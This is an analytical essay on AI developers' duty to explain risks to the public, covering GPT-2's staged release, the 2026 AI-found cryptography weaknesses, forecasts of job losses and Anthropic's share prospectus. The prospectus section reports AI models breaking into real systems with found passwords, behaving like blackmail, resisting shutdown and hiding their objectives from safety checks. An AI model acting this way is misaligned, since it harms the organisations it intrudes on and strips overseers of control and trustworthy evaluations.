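Four academic partners studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Among them, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was trained further on a specialised subject.

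Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size, and OpenAI treated the small difference between the top two as a reason to release the largest. Many readers who spotted a mistake explained it away because the story seemed plausible. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, and it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology.

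OpenAI's detector identified about 95 per cent of the text generated by the largest version of GPT-2. In August OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. If a website received a million genuine posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them would lead to 50,000 false accusations a day, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

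Solaiman and colleagues also monitored public forums for signs of abuse. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. These people seemed to have little technical skill, and the researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning had itself attracted some potential misusers. Monitoring forums is a good way to find amateurs but, as the researchers conceded, it reveals little about what organised criminals or states are doing. Several governments had experimented with the model.

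### Copies and critics

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. That month Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a full-sized copy of GPT-2, which two master's students at Brown University had built without any experience of language modelling, using computing worth about $50,000. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, argued that many others could do the same, and that a public model would help people build defences. A student in Munich who had also made a copy decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

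OpenAI's secrecy had therefore kept a model of this size from the public for six months. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to give the field a full example of one.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the initial academic reaction to the plan as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In reactions collected by Packt, the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl called the announcement a "win-win-win" for the company, because withholding good work made it look more important and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended the decision,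 arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The complaint about publicity is reasonable, since a company gains attention by calling its own product dangerous. But the claim that GPT-2 was "nothing special" looks mistaken in hindsight. OpenAI's researchers already suspected that their method would keep improving with more data and computing, and that method led to GPT-3 and then ChatGPT.

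### Which predictions came true

Jack Clark helped write the 2019 announcement and later moved to Anthropic. Clark (2024) reported in *Import AI 375* that every misuse the announcement listed had happened, though mostly much later and with far better systems. The damage so far was also smaller than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had missed the most disruptive use, which was publishing large amounts of low-grade text online to make money.

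Clark thinks the list went wrong because OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do. Few groups had OpenAI's skills, and abuse spread only when simple interfaces let ordinary people use the technology. He also regrets how little evidence supported the warning. The researchers had tested people's reactions to fake news but had run no experiment on impersonation.

OpenAI foresaw the kinds of harm involved, which is enough to create a duty to explain. Justifying the withholding of a particular model requires a better forecast, because a delay helps only if the harm would otherwise occur during that time. Nobody has shown that the nine-month delay prevented any abuse. It did give OpenAI's partners time to do their studies before release, although they could have done much of that work on a public model.

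Clark even suspects that the delay produced more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. In any case, the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell quickly, from $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024 by his rough estimate. Some later attempts at staged release failed much sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later.

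### The cryptography findings of 2026

Encryption keeps messages, payments and passwords private, and related methods prove who sent a message. Both depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the US standards agency, has issued "post-quantum" standards built on different mathematics. Organisations have been switching to the new standards slowly because no such computer exists yet.

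On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

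The companies had first gone to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

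Official statements about the threat seemed to conflict. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but a separate NSA notice on the same day described "a significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their switch. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible, though. The NSA notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), considers the discoveries together with the concern about quantum computers, and adds that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This matters mainly for data that must stay secret for a long time, such as twenty years. On 3 December, British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and affected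 cryptography in use, but they also saw no immediate threat.

People filled in the missing details with rumour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and described fears online that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Anthropic had added to the confusion by just publishing unrelated papers on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, so people were reading about possible flaws in the old encryption and its replacement at the same time. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had attended a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerned RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods.

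Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. The Rupture Brief reported that Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Other factors may have moved the price, but owners could not have learned from the statement whether their coins were safe.

### Who could check, and for how long the secret might hold

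In 2019, anyone who doubted OpenAI's claims about GPT-2 could try the small version, read samples from the large one and, from August, use a replica made at Brown University. The public has no comparable way to check the cryptography findings of 2026. Outsiders do not even know whether the findings break an algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two findings, because neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses them in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) and points out that some results are easier to check than others. A complete attack can be very easy to verify if it runs within hours on a weakened version of a scheme, because the finder can hand over the code and let others try it. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to judge,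 and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing.

The public has to trust the companies and the officials they briefed when it comes to the December findings. Christopher Soghoian, a board member of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, complains in *Silence at NIST, panic on X* that independent experts who could explain the findings are staying quiet and that NIST has said very little. The NSA has been the most useful source, although many cryptographers regard it as hostile. A neutral panel of independent cryptographers would help, because it could confirm how serious secret findings are without publishing how they work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a similar board to choose who gets early access to an unreleased model, so that auditors would not fear losing access over an unflattering result.

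The secret may not last long. Two companies found these weaknesses separately within months of each other, and they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." But it only has to last until enough organisations have switched, which gives the delay a clearer purpose than OpenAI's had in 2019. Because the companies are also withholding the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot work out how far behind the next finder might be.

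The 2026 warning is also easier to act on. In 2019 OpenAI advised the public to be more sceptical of what it read online and asked governments to monitor AI's effects on society, which was sensible but vague. In 2026 a bank can start moving to existing standards without knowing which old algorithm is weak. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance even listed several methods for operators of government systems to remove. Most individuals can only install updates and wait for their bank to act. A switch comes too late for people whose messages a foreign service has already recorded, and they have the strongest claim to know which encryption is affected.

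### Two rivals and one statement

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers but issued a warning together, which is good evidence that competition need not stop developers from explaining a danger. The case also weakens the argument that competition makes restraint futile. Both companies had found weaknesses, but withholding the details was still worthwhile because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to change their systems.

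The episode is much weaker evidence that rivals would accept a precaution that went against their interests. Publishing an attack first might have brought a company some prestige, but few customers, and it would have put the company's own systems at risk. In the two-company game, a company always gains by rushing, but here it may have gained nothing. Neither company promised in the statement to delay a model, and both opposed slowing cryptographic research, arguing that adversaries would make the same discoveries anyway. Their candour therefore also helped their case against new restrictions.

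The circumstances of the 2026 cryptography findings were unusually favourable. The companies had a discrete finding that they could report to a few people and keep from everyone else. Experts had spent years preparing a remedy, and the government had an agency that understood the problem and could tell others to act. Harms that build up gradually across a whole economy have none of these advantages, and GPT-2 had almost none. OpenAI was worried about the model's general ability to write, for which nobody had a remedy, and in August 2019 it wrote that it was unclear even whom to contact at other organisations about unreleased models.

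## What developers have told the public about jobs

Employment is the hardest test of the duty to explain because job losses would build up gradually across a whole economy, with no single event such as a leak or crash to reveal them. Employers decide whether to take on trainees, and interest rates and customers influence them as much as any model does, so developers only partly meet the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility. But people choose degrees and take out mortgages based on the work they expect to have years later, and a developer learns before they do what its next model will be able to do.

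### Rating tasks in 2023

In March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI and two other institutions published *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which estimated the share of American work that language models could speed up. (The first "GPTs" stands for "generative pre-trained transformers" and the second for "general-purpose technologies", such as the steam engine.) The researchers used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality, and gave the task one of three labels.

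- E0 means that it could not.
- E1 means that it could, using a chatbot alone.
- E2 means that it could, but only with extra software built on top of the model.

The raters were GPT-4, the researchers themselves, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. About 15 per cent of tasks were rated E1. E1 and E2 tasks together made up 47 per cent of the total in the human ratings and 56 per cent in GPT-4's.

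For their main figures on workers, the researchers counted each E2 task as half a task. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, would therefore have an exposure of 2 + (4 × 0.5) = 4 tasks out of ten, or 40 per cent. On this measure, about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent exposure, and about 19 per cent were in occupations with at least 50 per cent. The 19 per cent figure depends heavily on counting E2 tasks as half. Based on the human ratings, it would be 3 per cent if only E1 tasks counted and 49 per cent if E2 tasks counted in full.

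The study ranked translators, writers and public relations specialists among the most exposed occupations, and kitchen staff among the least. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. Some results looked odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Eloundou and colleagues admitted that their raters knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs.

High exposure does not mean that a job will disappear. Suppose a model halves the time spent on half of a translator's work, so that each translation takes 25 per cent fewer hours. If orders stay the same, the agency needs a quarter fewer translators. If lower prices bring in a third more orders, it needs the same number as before, and if orders double, it needs more. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how fast firms would adopt the technology, or whether it would help workers or replace them. That restraint was sensible. Anthropic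 notes in a 2026 labour-market study that a prominent earlier attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, and that most of them were still growing healthily a decade later.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He also said that the technology's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". This is a developer's own statement of the duty to explain. Axios reported that other leading AI executives had expressed the same concern, but only in private.

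The forecast included the numbers and dates that *GPTs are GPTs* lacked, but no probability. A forecast that something "could" happen isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. The probability also matters for planning, because a 5 per cent chance of mass unemployment calls for very different preparations from a 60 per cent chance.

Lichtenberg (2026), in the business magazine Fortune, traces how Amodei's later statements shifted. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, but someone who had followed these statements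 could not have told whether Amodei thought mass unemployment had become more or less likely.

Critics told Amodei that he was hyping his product. A prediction that AI will replace office staff is good advertising to employers who want a smaller payroll, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting a new model. In the two-company game, a company did better by staying silent than by being candid. When the subject is jobs, a company may gain more by exaggerating, so the public needs some way to distinguish warnings from marketing. This incentive does not show that Amodei exaggerated, and he also proposed a tax on AI companies that he said was against his own economic interest.

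### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic has also published data in its Economic Index, which began in 2025. The index sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether the user collaborates with Claude or hands over the whole task, which Anthropic calls automation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation accounted for 77 per cent of business uses through its programming interface, which firms use to build Claude into their own software, and about 50 per cent of uses in the ordinary chat service.

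By publishing these figures, the developer gave the public information that no outsider could have produced. But the figures cover only the use of that company's product, and a firm that automates a task does not necessarily employ fewer people.

Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 regular users to its June 2026 edition. Ten per cent thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job in the next year. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. Anthropic acknowledged that the sample was far from typical of the workforce. Only 12 per cent of respondents were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers.

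### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research body, published a model of the American economy up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides occupations into "cognitive" ones (management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 per cent of workers) and all others. In the model, AI raises output but displaces some cognitive workers. Unemployment rises if cognitive occupations lose workers faster than the rest of the economy hires them, which is likely when, for example, a software engineer has to become an electrician.

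| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
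| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that involves AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent depending on the scenario. The researchers' starting point for mid-2026 is that AI could be used for 14 per cent of tasks and is used for a tenth of those, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks, so the use of AI nearly triples even in the modest scenario.

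Amodei's range for unemployment began at 10 per cent. Only the extreme scenario reaches that level, and it ends near the bottom of his range.

The results also depend on how quickly pay adjusts, so a forecast of mass unemployment could prove wrong even if AI greatly reduced cognitive workers' pay. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive pay could fall freely, it would end up more than 42 per cent below its level without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly moved, 24 per cent would be unemployed.

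Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The paper does not necessarily represent Anthropic's views, and this choice is reasonable for academic economists, but it is less satisfactory in a developer's account to the public. In the public version, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic explains that the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, together with rapid adoption. Few organisations are better placed than Anthropic to judge how close such systems are. Its researchers asked 10,980 American adults what they expected. The typical answers were close to the substantial scenario, but most respondents knew far less than Anthropic about the next generation of models.

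The table suggests a fair limit to what developers owe the public. They can reasonably give probabilities for what their systems will be able to do, the subject of the first row. The outcome in the second row depends on millions of decisions by other people, so developers can only say what would follow if adoption were slow or fast.

To its credit, Anthropic published outside economists' criticisms that it had not yet resolved. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

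### What had happened by mid-2026

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the American payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records up to June 2026 and sorted occupations by the exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while employment in the rest had grown by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Roughly half of this gap comes from the fall in exposed jobs and half from growth elsewhere. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

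Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The pattern held when the researchers excluded technology firms and controlled for interest rates and remote work. But the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the pattern. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the ADP figures show larger gaps than national surveys do.

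SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in both Britain and the United States. In a study of only the jobs exposed to AI, a general fall in youth hiring could look like an effect of AI. The ADP comparison avoids this problem because it also covers less exposed jobs, where youth employment grew.

Amodei and others warned that firms would first stop creating and refilling junior posts and then replace existing staff. The payroll figures fit the first step fairly well, though the cause remains uncertain. They show no widespread replacement of existing staff.

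The fastest version of his forecast has failed. In June 2026, thirteen months after the interview, American unemployment was 4.2 per cent, a level that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. The rest of the forecast could still come true, because his longest horizon runs to May 2030. The scenarios are even harder to test, because they barely differ before 2028. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two should show how fast capabilities and adoption are growing, but other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

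Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagreed with Amodei's original timetable. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory also wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. In July 2027 people can check at least whether unemployment has risen. His finding is compatible with the payroll data, and he accepted that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had softened. Unemployment rates by occupation can miss this, because a graduate who has never had a job has no occupation.

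Anthropic's economists had also said in advance what would count as bad news. Fortune (2026) reported in March that their method would clearly detect a rise in unemployment from 3 to 6 per cent in the most exposed quarter of occupations. No such rise had occurred by then. Setting a threshold in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that it had expected whatever happened.

### Who should act

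On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a short statement warning that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the institutions needed to make AI complement people. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek (on leave at Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham (METR).

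The signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) also counted nearly two dozen employees of the two companies, along with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean. Some economists who had been sceptical of grand claims for AI signed too. Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he thought AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade.

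Signing the statement did not commit anyone's employer to anything, as Silicon Canals points out. The statement shows that people inside the companies think the danger deserves preparation now. But it addressed three groups without dividing the work among them, and it named no occupations or probabilities, so it gives a trainee accountant, for example, very little guidance.

Matt Bruenig had already argued in March that governments do not need new ideas to deal with AI's effects on the distribution of income. In *AI could destroy the labor market*, an essay in the online magazine The Argument, Bruenig (2026) writes that "boring, well-established social democratic policy approaches" will do. He thinks AI's direct effects, for example on education, are hard to predict and will each need their own solution.

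If he is right, governments can prepare without an accurate forecast from developers. A good welfare state supports people who lose their income whether the cause is AI, a recession or a factory closure. This is a strong argument against waiting for better predictions, but the United States has only part of such a welfare state. A companion piece, The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, proposes strengthening unemployment insurance, which every state already has. It cites the automation of telephone exchanges, in which operators who lost their jobs suffered but later generations found other work. The 2026 data show the opposite pattern, with newcomers worse off than established workers. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings, so it would do little for graduates who cannot get a first job.

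The cost would also depend heavily on which scenario came true. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI would take transfers of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 per cent better off. Clark told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), that policymakers "should get ready to spend".

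This leaves open how much the developers themselves should pay, a question that falls under the duty to answer for harm. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. For the tax to raise 9 per cent of GDP, that revenue would have to be three times GDP. The tax could cover a small part of the compensation needed in the extreme scenario, but most of it would have to come from general taxation or much heavier taxes on capital.

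In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will probably take decades to unfold, because people and organisations change much more slowly than the technology does. If they are right, the second row of the scenario table matters more than the first. Employers, professional bodies and governments would have more time to act, and more influence over the result, than Amodei's warning suggests.

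Developers influence how people use AI because they design the products. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic compared its chat services with Claude Code, a product for longer, more independent jobs. People who produced a blog post or article in chat typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session for the same kind of output contained one human prompt. The difference in delegation remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, and it concluded that the product probably mattered more than the model, though some of the difference reflects who chooses which product. A company that builds and promotes a product like Claude Code can foresee that its customers will hand over more of their work.

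### What a useful account would contain

A developer could give the public a regular forecast with probabilities, which would be much more useful than a warning or a set of scenarios. Most of the pieces already exist. *GPTs are GPTs* named occupations, Amodei gave a time range, and the Anthropic Institute set out its assumptions. Nobody at a frontier company has yet combined them in such a forecast.

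An entry, with invented numbers, might read: "We think there is a 70 per cent chance that in December 2028 the United States will have at least 20 per cent fewer customer service workers aged 22 to 25 than in June 2026. We assume that AI agents will be able to resolve most routine calls by the end of 2027 and that half of large employers will use them. If only a tenth of large employers use them, we put the chance at 15 per cent." A college could use this to plan its courses, and a school-leaver could weigh it against other advice. The entry would also separate the developer's knowledge of its systems from its guesses about employers.

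The developer would have to say in advance which statistics will determine whether its forecast was right, and revisit the forecast on the stated date. A simple way to score it is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If mass unemployment never came, a company that gave it a 90 per cent chance would score 0.81, and one that said 30 per cent would score 0.09. If it did come, they would score 0.01 and 0.49 respectively. One result is weak evidence, but over dozens of forecasts a company that exaggerates to impress customers, or plays down harm to reassure voters, would have a visibly poor record.

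Outsiders can do part of this work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, collected predictions from economists and AI experts. But outsiders cannot see unreleased models, and the disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union do not cover effects on jobs, so for now the public depends on what developers choose to publish.

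## Anthropic's share prospectus: what investors are told and what the public is told

Developers can choose what to publish about jobs, but a company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers what could go wrong. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. Most of the document is a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to potential investors.

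Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of "risk factors" in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. The prospectus of SpaceX, a rival that had gone public in June, had 38 out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's 15,600. Length is a poor guide to danger, though, since the second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers.

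### What Anthropic told investors

Some of the warnings about losing control of AI describe events that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills recounts that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also wrote that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.

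Anthropic also doubts that it will always notice such behaviour. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This matters for the duty to explain, because a developer can report only the dangers that its tests reveal.

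Anthropic wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other weapons. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have already circumvented them.

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI industry writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic was now making the argument from competition to its future shareholders as well.

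A week later Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added a sentence to the risk factors. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, and meeting it would trigger extra safety rules.

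In the passage that made headlines, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Nolan also found warnings that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. If the second warning is right, insurance would not make up for what a developer could not pay itself.

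### Why a company would put this in writing

A company racing its competitors has good reasons to keep such things quiet, but under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought its shares can sue if the registration statement contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact that the rules require. They do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly, so they too have reasons to press for disclosure.

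A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. American courts decide whether an event that may never happen is material by considering both its probability and its size. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that would destroy a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, and few lawyers would advise leaving such a risk out of a prospectus.

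Suppose an investor buys Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 and sells them at $50 after it emerges that the company left a serious safety problem out of its prospectus. The investor can claim up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. A hospital that lost its patient records because of the same safety problem can claim nothing under this law.

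The lists are so long because, under these rules, leaving out a risk can cost a company billions, while adding a page costs almost nothing. The SEC tries to discourage length by requiring a short summary whenever the risk factors run past 15 pages, and Anthropic's run to 93. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

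The law also shapes the wording. Courts have treated it as misleading to describe a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. This is one reason for a company to use wording like Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". For events that have not yet happened, "could" is the safest word. The rules do not require a probability, and stating one gives a disappointed shareholder a specific figure to challenge. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but that protection does not cover a company's first public sale of shares.

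The prospectus can be milder than what the company's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. The complaint seems fair, because a reader can't tell from that sentence whether the company shares the concerns, or how strongly.

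### A second prospectus, for everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects instead in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus presents every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic. He points out that the modern prospectus grew out of the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. Anthropic's covers those risks with "unusual zeal", he writes. He proposes that the company also file a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else.

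If a tutoring firm built its service on Claude and taught thousands of pupils a faulty method, the questions relevant to Anthropic's prospectus would be whether the firm might cancel its contract and whether anyone might sue. Parents would want to know how often the model makes such mistakes, who checks its work, and who pays for the extra lessons.

This gap is wider than it first looks because, under the legal test, a harm to outsiders matters to an investment only if it hurts the company through a lawsuit, a lost customer or a new regulation. If the victims can't trace the harm or prove it, it may never cost Anthropic anything, and then securities law gives the company no reason to mention it. The duty to disclose is therefore weakest for harms that fall entirely on outsiders. Chakravorti's example is deskilling, the loss of ability in people who lean on software. A doctor whose skills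 fade over several years is unlikely to sue the developer. Chakravorti found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention deskilling at all.

Chakravorti looks for other omissions by comparing the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks, which he compiled with Oxfam from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports. His examples of people the prospectus leaves out are someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. These harms are real, but they come from the AI industry and automated decisions generally. The Kenyan workers, for example, were labelling text for OpenAI. A statement from Anthropic would be more useful if it covered what its own products and suppliers had done.

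Chakravorti would start with people who work alongside AI. The company would have to state what has worked in supervising AI, including who checks its output and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He also wants to know whether customers' productivity gains depend on poor oversight. He thinks investors need these answers too, because a product that looks profitable only because nobody counts the cost of checking it may disappoint them later.

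Chakravorti can appeal to a duty that Anthropic already has. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served those people. Chakravorti judges that Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe its efforts but not the results. The law also does little for the public, because the company owes the statement to its shareholders, nobody outside has to audit it, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

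A public risk statement would therefore need somebody to check it. The prospectus is a useful model because no official vouches for it. Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Buyers' right to sue keeps it truthful, as do the investigations that the banks and directors carry out because they might have to pay. For a public statement, a regulator could fine a company for leaving out what it knew, and independent evaluators with access to the company's models and incident records could test the main claims before publication.

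Liability alone would probably produce another 90 pages of hedged statements about what could happen. A better rule would mainly require facts about the past year, which are harder to hedge: how many serious incidents the company recorded, how many complaints of harm it received and upheld, how long it took to respond, and how much compensation it paid. Forecasts like the sample entry on customer service jobs could follow in a separate part, and the law could protect honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

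### Unread pages, advertising and legal cover

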